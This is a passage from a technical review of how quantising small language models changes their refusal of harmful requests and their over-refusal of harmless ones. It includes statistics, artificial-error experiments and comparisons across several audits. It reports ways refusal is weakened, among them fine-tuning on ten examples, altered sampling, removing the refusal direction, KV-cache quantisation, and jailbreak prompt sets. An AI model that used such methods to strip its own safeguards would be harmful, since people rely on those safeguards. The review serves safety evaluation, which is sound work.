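Qwen3 had shifted by +10.0 points on the 200 exploratory prompts, and Llama by −14.5. Both effects shrank on new prompts, as effects chosen for being large usually do. Researchers who stopped at the exploratory set would have reported two strong shifts on jailbreak prompts, in opposite directions.

Llama's 4-bit build also refused more harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, 15.2% compared with 9.5%, while its refusal rate on XSTest's plainly worded safe questions barely changed. Its apparent gain in safety seems to come from refusing jailbreak-style wording more often rather than from detecting harm better. But Kaya had not preregistered the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style prompts and did not correct it for multiple tests. Over-refusal fell in the two Qwen models, by 6.4 percentage points on XSTest for Qwen2.5 and by 8.6 points on the harmless jailbreak-style prompts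 for Qwen3.

The opening explains part of the contrast between Llama's two results. When Kaya repeated the jailbreak test with a short generic opening supplied, Llama's shift nearly disappeared (−1.3 points). Llama therefore seems to shift only when it writes its own opening, as one would expect if the rounding mainly affected its first few tokens. The supplied opening also made the original model more compliant, so the two versions of the test are not exactly comparable. Qwen2.5 did not become more compliant in this version (−3.3 points). Its shift may need a more strongly compliant opening or depend on the type of request.

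All three models are small. Larger models usually lose less accuracy when quantised to 4 bits, so these shifts are a poor guide to the size of any effect in a 70-billion-parameter model.

### The standard error of a paired shift

Both versions of a model answer the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise than one between two separate samples. As before, let $g$ be the share of prompts that only the build refuses and $\ell$ the share that only the original refuses. Give each prompt a score $d$ of +1 if only the build refuses, −1 if only the original refuses, and 0 if the labels agree. The mean of $d$ is the shift $s = g - \ell$. The mean of $d^2$ is the churn $c = g + \ell$, because both kinds of change count as 1 when squared. The variance of $d$ is therefore $c - s^2$, and with $n$ prompts the standard error of the shift is

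$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{c - s^2}{n}}.$$

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the same variance for changes in accuracy.

In the jailbreak test, the original Llama complied with 54 of the 400 prompts that its 4-bit build refused, and the 4-bit build complied with 13 that the original refused. Churn is therefore 67/400, or 16.75%, and the refusal rate rises by 41/400, or 10.25 points. The standard error is $\sqrt{(0.1675 - 0.0105)/400} = 0.0198$. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±3.9 points, so the interval for the change in compliance is −14.1 to −6.4 points. Kaya's own interval, from redrawing the prompts at random 10,000 times, is −14.0 to −6.2. Treating the two sets of replies as independent samples would have given a margin of ±6.7 points.

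McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose labels changed. If the 67 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split as uneven as 54 to 13 would occur about one time in two million. Kaya used the exact form of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) found that this form misses real differences more often than the common alternatives do, so a non-significant result from it is slightly weaker evidence of no difference than it seems.

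The 333 prompts with unchanged labels have no effect on McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out prompts whose labels are unlikely to change, because they add computation without helping to detect a difference. For refusal, that would mean using fewer blunt requests and more borderline ones. The measured shift would then be larger than on a general set of prompts, so it would not show how much the refusal rate changes for ordinary users.

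### Results for MXFP4

MXFP4 had its largest effect on Llama, whose compliance with the 400 jailbreak prompts fell by 16.0 points, from 45% to 29%. The table gives the remaining shifts in percentage points, with those of the default integer build in brackets. A positive figure means more compliance or more harmful content in the first five rows, and more over-refusal in the next two.

| Test | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
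|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, eight tokens supplied | −0.7 (+6.2) | −4.1 (0.0) | −0.4 (−1.6) |
| Harmful requests, two tokens supplied | +3.6 (+6.8) | −5.9 (+0.4) | +0.7 (+1.1) |
| Harmful requests, no opening supplied | +0.9 (+2.7) | −5.0 (−2.0) | −0.2 (+0.2) |
| 200 exploratory jailbreak prompts | +1.0 (+5.0) | −11.0 (−14.5) | −0.5 (+10.0) |
| SORRY-Bench | +3.2 (+3.2) | −8.5 (−5.0) | −1.0 (+3.8) |
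| Refusal of XSTest's safe questions | +6.0 (−6.4) | +1.2 (−0.4) | +4.8 (+1.2) |
| Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts | +1.9 (−1.0) | +4.8 (+5.7) | −1.4 (−8.6) |
| Likelihood loss per token | 0.265 (0.144) | 0.069 (0.038) | 0.221 (0.138) |

With MXFP4, Llama became less compliant in every test of harmful requests. When no opening was supplied, its rate of harmful replies fell from 6.4% to 1.4%, and 29 of the 30 changed labels went in that direction. MXFP4 had a larger effect than the integer format on the 400 test prompts but a smaller one on the 200 exploratory prompts, so it is less clear which format affects Llama more. Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts also rose, from 9.5% to 14.3%, as it did with the integer build, but this result is also exploratory.

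The last row shows the average fall in the natural logarithm of each token's probability when a build predicts the original's own replies to 200 harmless prompts. For Qwen2.5 in MXFP4, a loss of 0.265 means a typical token's probability fell by about 23%, compared with 13% in the integer build. This was the largest loss among the builds Kaya analysed, yet the MXFP4 build's harmful continuations did not increase when eight tokens were supplied. The integer build, with about half the loss, shifted by 6.2 points. By this measure, therefore, weaker refusal is not simply a by-product of a weaker model. Kaya did not run any ordinary test of ability, which might have ranked the builds differently.

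Over-refusal in Qwen2.5 rose in the MXFP4 build and fell in the integer build. The original refused 26.0% of XSTest's safe questions, the MXFP4 build 32.0% and the integer build 19.6%. Neither change from the original is significant after correction, but the two builds are 12.4 points apart. Testing only one of them would give a misleading idea of how "4-bit Qwen2.5" treats harmless questions.

The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5 also had a fault unrelated to refusal. In 10.5% of its replies to 200 harmless prompts, it continued past the end of its answer and invented another message from the user. None of the other builds Kaya checked did this, including MXFP4 builds of Llama, Qwen3 and a smaller Qwen2.5 model. The fault still appeared in 8.5% of replies when Kaya converted the rounded weights back to BF16, so the cause must be the rounded weights and not the software's MXFP4 arithmetic. A test limited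 to short replies or refusal rates could easily miss it.

These MXFP4 builds quantised only the weights and used plain rounding to the nearest value. They give no information about W4A4 builds or NVFP4. An MXFP4 build with calibrated rounding or another rule for choosing scales would also have different errors.

### Artificial errors of the same size

*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already compared rounding with artificial noise of equal size by testing how well models predicted the last word of a passage. In BLOOM models the two did similar harm, but in LLaMA models the noise did much more. Noise that was larger for larger numbers did the least harm in every model. Error size alone evidently could not predict the effect on general ability, and Kaya applied the same idea to refusal.

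As before, $E$ is the rounding error in a weight matrix $W$, here from the default integer build. Suppose four neighbouring weights have errors of 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 and −0.04. Kaya made four kinds of artificial error:

- The mirrored error reverses every sign, giving −0.02, 0.01, −0.03 and 0.04.
- A shuffled error puts the same values in a random order within each group of 64 weights, for example −0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01.
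- A Gaussian error replaces the values with random numbers from a normal distribution, scaled so that each row's squared errors have the same sum as before.
- A scaled error multiplies every value by a half or by two.

Kaya ran the full set only for the two combinations of model and test that had shown a clear shift. For Qwen3 in the supplied-opening test, Kaya tried the mirrored error, two shuffled errors and one Gaussian error, and all four results were within 1.1 points of the original's. The table gives the results for the other two models in percentage points.

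| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5, harmful content after a supplied opening | Llama, compliance with jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

To check the method, Kaya also added the real error $E$ to the BF16 weights and ran the result as a 16-bit model. The shifts were +4.8 and −10.7, close to those of the real builds.

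The random errors averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, and both averages are compatible with zero. Reversing the error reversed the estimated shift. If $f(a)$ is the shift when the error is multiplied by $a$, it splits into a part that changes sign with the error and a part that does not:

$$\frac{f(1) - f(-1)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{f(1) + f(-1)}{2}.$$

These are +4.6 and +1.6 points for Qwen2.5 and −7.0 and −3.3 points for Llama, so most of each shift depends on the direction of the error. The effect was also almost proportional to the error's size, at +4.6 points per unit of error in Qwen2.5 and −7.2 in Llama. The first-order argument about decision margins predicts both patterns.

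At half the real quantisation error, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Its log-likelihood fell by only 0.005 per token, which raises perplexity by about half a per cent. A developer who checked only perplexity would probably have missed the change in compliance.

Kaya concludes that the specific rounding error determines the direction of each shift. For Llama, the evidence against a general tendency is weaker. All three shuffled errors reduced its compliance, by 4.8 points on average, and the part of the shift that does not change sign is up to a third of the whole. There were also only six random draws. Llama's had a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so a seventh random error could quite possibly have had as large an effect. The results therefore suggest that any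 error this large can shift refusal by several points, in a direction that depends on the error's details. They do not show that rounding harms refusal more than random noise of the same size.

If so, other rounding methods should give different shifts even at the same number of bits, and they did. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points. It failed completely on Qwen2.5, whose likelihood loss rose to 9.3 per token, so Kaya excluded that build. Q4_K_M, the common llama.cpp format, shifted neither model significantly, although it changed the labels of 15.8% of prompts for Qwen2.5 and 11.5% for Llama. Qwen2.5's MLX build with groups of 32 weights uses the same 5 bits per weight as Q4_K_M, but it shifted by 4.1 points.

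Even the choice of calibration text can matter, at least for accuracy. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) made GPTQ and AWQ builds of four models with five random samples from the same body of text. In five of eight comparisons, which method was more accurate depended on the sample. For Qwen2.5 7B on school maths problems, GPTQ was 2.2 points more accurate than AWQ with one sample and 2.3 points less accurate with another.

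All of Kaya's artificial errors came from the integer format, and they cannot explain the MXFP4 results. The two formats' errors point in almost unrelated directions, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.11 in Qwen2.5 and 0.07 in Llama. MXFP4's errors are also about a quarter larger. In Llama, the part of the MXFP4 error that lies along the integer error is about 9% as large as the integer error itself ($0.07 \times 0.118/0.093$, where 0.118 and 0.093 are the typical relative errors of MXFP4 and the integer format). At −7.2 points per unit, that part would lower compliance by less than one point, whereas MXFP4 lowered it by 16. Nearly all of the MXFP4 effect must have another source, which could be the specific pattern of MXFP4's errors or a general tendency of Llama to refuse more when disturbed. Mirroring and shuffling the MXFP4 errors would help decide between these, but Kaya did not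 do this.

### Movement along the refusal direction

Kaya also measured how far each build moved the model's activations along its refusal direction just before the model began or continued its reply. If this movement explained the shifts in compliance, the projection onto that direction should fall in Qwen2.5, which became more compliant, and rise in Llama, which became less compliant.

Both predictions held for the default 4-bit builds. In the supplied-opening test, Qwen2.5's projection fell by 0.80 with the real error and rose by 0.13 with the mirrored error. Halving the real error reduced the fall to 0.36, and doubling it increased the fall to 2.16. In the jailbreak test, Llama's projection rose by 0.13 with the real error and fell by the same amount with the mirrored error.

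But the projection also moved in builds that behaved normally. In Qwen2.5, MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61 and one build with Gaussian error lowered it by 0.66, and neither build became significantly more compliant. The default 4-bit build lowered it by 1.42 on jailbreak prompts, far more than in the supplied-opening test, but its compliance on those prompts did not change significantly. Llama's double-size error produced the largest fall in compliance, but it moved the projection in the wrong direction, by −0.33.

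Across 15 builds of Qwen2.5, the correlation between projection and compliance was −0.44, which could be due to chance. Across 14 builds of Llama it was −0.54, just past the usual threshold for significance. A developer could not safely use the projection in place of a refusal test.

### How many prompts it takes to show equivalence

A test with too few prompts can miss a real difference, so a non-significant shift does not show that two versions refuse equally often. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard remedy. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example those within ±5 points. The versions count as equivalent if the whole 90% interval for the shift lies inside that margin. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

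Kaya set the equivalence margin at ±5 points. In the supplied-opening test, the 90% interval was −3.0 to +3.0 for Llama's default 4-bit build and −3.6 to +0.4 for Qwen3's. By the judge's labels, both were therefore equivalent to their originals. The human labels could not confirm this, as their interval for Llama ran from −9.1 to +10.7. Qwen3's result on jailbreak prompts is also inconclusive. Its shift of +3.8 points is not significant after correction, but the 95% interval reaches +7.5, and a shift of that size would matter.

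The sample needed follows from the standard error. If the true shift is zero, the variance of $d$ is simply the churn $c$. For a margin $m$, Lakens's formula then becomes

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2\, c}{m^2}.$$

Here $z_{\alpha} = 1.645$ sets the 5% level of each test, and $z_{\beta/2} = 1.282$ gives 80% power, so a build with no shift would fail 10% of the time at each end of the margin and pass the other 80% of the time. With churn of 18%, as in Kaya's 4-bit Qwen2.5 and Llama builds, a margin of ±5 points requires about 620 prompts. A margin of ±1 point requires 25 times as many, or about 15,400.

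Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 and would give about 446 and 11,130 prompts, but a build with no shift would then pass only 60% of the time, not the intended 80%. The test needs more prompts if there is a small true shift. If the refusal rate had moved by 2 points, showing with 80% power that it stayed within ±5 points would take more than 1,200 prompts.

Developers rarely state such a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as accurate as its original, and found none with a margin set in advance. Singh also compared 1,707 pairs of test results from original and compressed models. Churn was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 pairs the two accuracies were exactly equal, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

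The usual public prompt sets are too small for a strict margin. The harmful prompts in AdvBench, SORRY-Bench, XSTest and the test portion of WildJailbreak add up to 3,160. Combined, they could establish equivalence only to within about ±2.2 points at 18% churn. If churn were only 3%, the level of Qwen3's 8-bit build, about 2,600 prompts would be enough for ±1 point.

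## Audits of refusal across quantised models

Several surveys have tested refusal in more quantised models than Kaya did, though with fewer controls. Nearly all cover weight-only builds in integer formats, and their results conflict. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, and refusal fell in every build made with the calibrated methods AWQ and GPTQ. Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*. In seven of them, harmful requests succeeded no more often with the 4-bit AWQ build than with the original model.

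*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad surveys. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), the survey showed that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal, and that moderate 4-bit quantisation sometimes preserved trustworthiness better than coarser compression did.

Three more groups tested AWQ at 4 bits: Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, 2025); Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Q-resafe*, 2025); and Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (*Jagged Robustness*, 2026). The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to an unwanted reply, using each group's own definition of "unwanted". The figures for Kadadekar's models come from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), a longer account of the same experiments.

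| Audit | Model | Unwanted reply | Original | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banterhearts | Llama 3.2 1B | No refusal | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Banterhearts | Qwen2.5 1.5B | No refusal | 8.2 | 24.5 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3 3B | Successful attack | 18.5 | 36.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Successful attack, altered sampling | 29.8 | 42.4 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Not judged safe | 6.9 | 10.5 |
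| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Not judged safe | 15.2 | 16.9 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | Compliance | 56.7 | 60.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Compliance | 14.7 | 11.0 |

The prompts and definitions differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful. These changes range from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 37.4. SmolLM3 had the weakest refusal of Prasad and Pal's nine models before quantisation, so its large change fits the argument about decision margins. Llama 3.2 1B doesn't fit, because the unquantised model refused every prompt and should have had few borderline cases.

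### Software and judges in Kadadekar's audit

Kadadekar's six models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the builds are in GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, at precisions from 16 bits down to about 2.5. Five others use AWQ and six use GPTQ. Each build answered 220 harmful prompts, 100 from AdvBench and 120 jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar measured quality separately, mainly with BERTScore, which compares a reply with a reference text.

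In nine builds, seven of them AWQ or GPTQ, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved. No build in Q4_K_M, the common 4-bit GGUF format, changed refusal by more than 2.7 points. Taken at face value, these results suggest that Q4_K_M is far safer than AWQ or GPTQ.

The two sets of figures come from different measures. The falls of 12 to 68 points match the keyword counts in the technical report, while the 2.7-point limit for Q4_K_M comes from a judge model, Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, as measured first by keyword counts and then by the judge.

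| Model | Original | Q4_K_M | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.6 / 100 | 90.5 / 99.5 | 31.8 / 62.6 | 25.5 / 55.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4 / 100 | 66.4 / 100 | 53.6 / 77.3 | 55.5 / 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.1 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 90.5 | 59.5 / 75.5 | 36.4 / 62.3 |
| Phi-2 | 58.6 / 70.0 | 55.0 / 72.7 | – | 3.2 / 41.9 |

The keyword matcher showed Q4_K_M lowering refusal in Llama 3.2 3B by 10 points, but the judge showed no effect. The matcher searched for about fifteen stock phrases and missed contractions such as "I can't". It detected refusals in 36.8% of replies from the 2.5-bit build of Llama 3.2 1B, while the judge detected them in 97.7%. For one of Kadadekar's nine dangerous builds, a 3.5-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal rate fell by 13.6 points according to the matcher but only 3.6 according to the judge, which is below the audit's own 10-point threshold.

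The judge's labels are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the items and agreed with the judge on 89.9%, although two models can make the same mistakes. By the judge's labels, the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the table still had refusal rates 16 to 44 percentage points lower than the originals. Kadadekar's summary of these labels gives changes of up to 57 points, more than the technical report's tables show, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

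A bigger problem is that the software changed along with the format. The baselines and all the GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in the Transformers library. Banterhearts reports that the prompts and templates were the same, but the two programs may still have added different markers around the user's message. Xie and colleagues found that such a difference alone can change compliance. The comparison doesn't include a run of the 16-bit originals in Transformers, which would have separated the effect of the software from that of the format.

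Some other results also suggest that more than rounding changed. For Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ raised BERTScore by 8.5 points and ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, by 27.3. Banterhearts attributes these increases to the model writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals, but the scores came from other tasks, such as summarisation and question answering, so compliance with harmful requests could not have raised them. Rounding alone is unlikely to bring summaries so much closer to the reference texts. A difference in how the programs formatted prompts or ended replies is a more likely cause.

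Kaya found no loss of refusal close to 20 points in AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B. The prompts and builds were different, but this result is another reason not to treat Kadadekar's figures as typical of either method.

### Quality scores and internal signals as substitutes for a refusal test

Kadadekar mainly asked whether a developer could skip the refusal test when a build's quality had held up. The audit compared every pairing of a quality measure with a safety measure, 36 in all. Each pair rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. Each model had at most about ten builds, so some of these relationships could easily be due to chance. The doubts about software also weaken the evidence from the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Still, the conclusion that good quality is no substitute for testing refusal agrees with Kaya's results, in which compliance shifted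 with a very small loss of likelihood.

Internal measurements did not identify the dangerous builds either. Kadadekar examined 17 of the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ builds and found that changes in the uncertainty of the first token did not distinguish the dangerous ones from the others. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of builds that kept refusing.

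A score based on the wording of refusals did better. It measures whether a model's refusals have become longer and more varied than the original's. It flagged all ten builds that Kadadekar had classed as dangerous or nearly so, and put 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar chose its features and thresholds using the same builds. The dangerous builds were also those with large falls in refusal rate as measured by keyword matching, which misses more refusals when their wording varies. The score may therefore partly predict the matcher's errors.

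Prosvirnin and colleagues studied a different internal signal in six models. They read out the words that each layer was most likely to produce just before the reply, and counted those related to danger or refusal. Their measure is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt activates more of these words than a harmless one, where 0.5 means the count does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt. In Qwen3 1.7B, this probability fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 at 4 bits, with no visible loss of safety. The share of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%, and refusals rose from 38.3% to 40.3%.

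The experiment also included a Qwen3 4B model edited to remove its refusal direction. If rounding undoes small edits to the weights, refusal should return at 4 bits. The internal measure rose from 0.59 to 0.68, and harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of about nine of the 313 prompts. But the model still didn't refuse any of the prompts in recognisable words, so rounding restored very little of the lost behaviour.

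### No method was safest on every model

Kharinaev and colleagues first compared four quantisation methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and later extended the audit to 66 builds. They filtered an existing prompt set down to 1,067 questions that a model would likely refuse. On these questions, the method that did best for Llama at 4 bits did worst for Mistral.

| Share of replies judged safe (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
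|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK keeps a few important parts of the weights at higher precision. QuIP# and AQLM round weights in groups, choosing from a stored list of patterns, instead of rounding each weight separately. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits did better than QuIP# at 4 bits and about as well as AWQ at 4 bits, so the number of bits alone did not predict which build was safest. According to Kaya, the larger audit of 66 builds also found that no method was consistently safest.

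This audit has unusually good labels because five trained linguists read the replies of four versions of Llama, and the judge model used for the rest agreed with them 92% of the time. The difference between QUIK and AWQ for Llama depended on the prompts. The two were almost equal on the original, broader prompt set, at about 93.2% each, but nearly 4 points apart on the filtered questions.

A multiple-choice test of safety knowledge was much less informative. The original Llama and a version with its refusal direction removed both scored 73.9%, but the original gave safe replies to 93.1% of the filtered questions and the modified version to only 63.3%. A model can evidently identify the safe answer without refusing harmful requests. Much of the earlier work that Kharinaev and colleagues review used multiple-choice tests, so its reassuring results provide little evidence about refusal.

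### Broken replies counted as compliance

Low precision can make a model repeat itself or produce nonsense. A judge that must choose between refusal and compliance may label such a reply as compliance because it contains no refusal. The loss of capability then looks like a loss of safety.

Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit integer rounding raised Qwen3 1.7B's compliance on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 3.1% to 42.0%. They counted a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. When asked for an insult, for example, the model wrote several sentences about "insinuating" and then repeated them.

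Of the replies, 77.6% were labelled as compliant and 42.0% were incoherent, so at least 19.6% were both and at most 58.0% were coherent and compliant. In the original model, at least 53.6% were coherent and compliant, even if every incoherent reply was labelled as compliant. Coherent compliance therefore rose by at most 4.4 points, while labelled compliance rose by 20.9, so most of the apparent loss of safety came from incoherent text. This bound depends on a rough measure of incoherence, and a reply could give harmful instructions before it starts repeating.

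The problem came from the build rather than from 4-bit storage in general. With AWQ, only 7.6% of the same model's replies were incoherent. Prosvirnin and colleagues stored the same model in NF4, a 4-bit format whose unevenly spaced levels suit normally distributed weights, and saw no rise in harmful replies.

The larger Qwen3 4B stayed mostly coherent under plain integer rounding, and its compliance on 300 SORRY-Bench prompts rose from 14.7% to 19.0%. Agnihotri and colleagues do not report the churn, but if it were 18%, as in some of Kaya's tests, the margin of error would be about ±4.8 points, so the 4.3-point rise could be due to chance. Compliance with requests to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is less likely to be due to chance. Each request in these tests followed five worked examples, so the rates may not match those in ordinary use.

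Kharinaev and colleagues gave errors a separate class in their human labels. For the 2-bit QuIP# version of Llama, safe replies fell by 11.8 points, while unsafe replies rose by 6.1 and errors by 5.6. With only safe and unsafe labels, the measured fall in safe replies would have been 11.8 points if errors counted as unsafe, but about 6 if they counted as safe.

Audits that use only greedy decoding may overstate incoherence in moderately damaged builds. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a 2-bit build of Qwen3 32B fell into loops in 28.8% of its replies with greedy decoding and 18.0% at a temperature of 0.6. The 8-billion-parameter version looped almost every time at either setting.

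A keyword search can also miss refusals. Prosvirnin and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B trained to explain that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative. A keyword search found no refusals in its replies, although the automated judge marked only 34.5% of them as harmful. Changing how a model refuses can change the measured refusal rate more than quantisation does.

### Labels that change without quantisation

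Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusal labels vary when the same unquantised model answers the same prompt repeatedly. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts twenty times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

Even with greedy decoding, where the seed should make no difference, the label changed at least once in five runs for 5% to 12% of prompts. Part of this variation came from the arithmetic on the server. For Qwen2.5 7B, the five replies were identical for only 154 prompts (17.6%). The judge also gave different labels to identical text for 9 of those 154.

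Larsen's labels include partial compliance, which makes changes more common. Counting it as refusal lowered the average share of changed prompts from 24.9% to 11.4%. Five runs also give more chances for labels to differ than the two replies in a typical audit, so these figures are not directly comparable with Kaya's churn. They still confirm that an audit needs a repeated run of the original model.

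Prasad and Pal tested each model in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit form at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and six safety models judged about 322,000 replies. Raising the temperature made individual decisions much less stable, and up to 53% of them changed at a temperature of 1, although the average rate of successful attacks changed little. The combined effect of quantisation and temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and at most slightly larger.

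Repeating the runs still would not show that quantisation is worse than any other disturbance of the same size because, as Kaya points out, none of the earlier audits included artificial errors for comparison. The audits can show that a particular build refuses less often, but not whether its format is the reason.

### Calibration data and fine-tuning

Some quantisation methods also train the model, and the training examples can do more harm than the rounding. Chen and colleagues measured how often Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B complied with AdvBench requests after quantisation with three different data sets of only ten examples each. One set was harmless, another paired harmless-looking instructions with replies that encouraged obedience, and the third paired harmful requests with harmful answers.

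QLoRA trains a small set of extra weights on top of a quantised model. Training on harmless examples raised the 4-bit Llama model's compliance from 0.3% to 42.3%, and training on harmful examples raised it to 85.3%. For AQLM, which also included fine-tuning here, the corresponding figures were 18.5% and 77.4%. Quality scores fell much less than compliance rose.

Most of this damage probably came from the fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the 8-bit QLoRA build complied with 41.7% of requests, almost as many as the 4-bit build. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit build should have complied with far fewer. The comparison does not include the 16-bit original fine-tuned on the same ten examples, which would show how much rounding adds.

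Chen and colleagues tested AWQ with sampling settings chosen to weaken refusal, so the AWQ results should be compared with the original Llama model at the same settings. That model complied with 29.8% of requests, and AWQ raised this to 42.4%, an increase of 12.6 points. A comparison with the ordinary baseline would suggest an increase of 42 points.

GPTQ does not train the model to imitate its calibration text, so a few harmful examples in that text should do far less damage than they would in training data. The maker of a quantised model still has to state whether the process included training, and on what data, because the label "4-bit" doesn't include that information.

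### Restoring refusal after quantisation

Q-resafe is Chen and colleagues' method for repairing a quantised model. It uses the 16-bit original to help construct examples of preferred and rejected replies, then trains the quantised model on them with direct preference optimisation. To preserve the model's other abilities, it changes only the weights that seem most important for safety. Chen and colleagues report that this restores safety to about the original's level with little loss of usefulness.

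The method needs the original model, a set of preference examples and another round of training, so it loses much of the convenience of post-training quantisation. It could also raise over-refusal, so a repaired build needs testing on harmless prompts too. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes a more direct correction that moves the quantised weights back towards directions associated with safe behaviour. Kadadekar cites two further methods, by Wee and colleagues (2025) and Tan and colleagues (2026), that add a safety objective to quantisation itself, but does not test either.

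Testing several builds and keeping the one that behaves most like the original may take fewer resources than repairing one. In Kharinaev and colleagues' results, switching from QuIP# to QUIK at 4 bits raised Llama's share of safe replies by 8.8 percentage points without any repair. This approach works only if the developer tests the chosen build again on new prompts, because picking the best of several noisy results makes that build look better than it is.

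### What carries over to MXFP4 and NVFP4

The lessons about measurement apply to any format. An auditor testing an MXFP4 or NVFP4 build can also mistake broken text for compliance or random variation for an effect of rounding, or change the software along with the format. Good quality scores are no more reliable as a substitute for a refusal test in these formats than in others. Calibration data still matters, because developers also use GPTQ to make MXFP4 and NVFP4 builds.

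The rankings from these audits do not carry over to MXFP4 or NVFP4. Q4_K_M mixes precisions and uses about 4.85 bits per weight, more than MXFP4, so a small shift in Q4_K_M is no evidence that an MXFP4 build of the same model will behave well. AWQ's poor results in Kadadekar's audit are equally weak evidence against NVFP4. Prosvirnin and colleagues' NF4 builds have unevenly spaced levels, as MXFP4 and NVFP4 do, but the levels and scales differ from those of both formats. Kaya's integer and MXFP4 builds of the same model sometimes shifted in opposite directions.

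The audits also leave out most large models. The largest model in Kadadekar's audit has under 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Prosvirnin and colleagues' audit has 9 billion. Nearly all the prompts are in English. Models usually receive less safety training in other languages, so their refusals there may be closer to the boundary between refusing and complying, and quantisation may change them more often.

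W4A4 builds need separate tests. *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs* examined seven ways of approximating activations, some of them forms of quantisation, and found that safety declined in all ten models. This result is a reason for concern about W4A4, but it does not show how large the effect would be in MXFP4 or NVFP4.

Quantising the key-value cache may also change how often a model refuses. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity barely changed, and no cache precision was safe for every model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a paper with the same main title, repeated the test on four models with sampling instead of greedy decoding. The share of lost refusals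 stayed within 5 percentage points of the greedy result. At 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing while refusal in Qwen2.5 7B collapsed. Two servers running the same NVFP4 weights could therefore have very different refusal rates if they store the cache differently.

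## Released and hosted models: what developers test and what is served

In October 2026, Reflection announced Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, far more than the models in most refusal audits. Its NVFP4 build uses 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4). *Beam Model Technical Report* gives refusal rates for each of the three formats in which Reflection released the model.

| | BF16 | FP8 (8-bit floating point) | NVFP4 |
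|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected (%) | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.5 |
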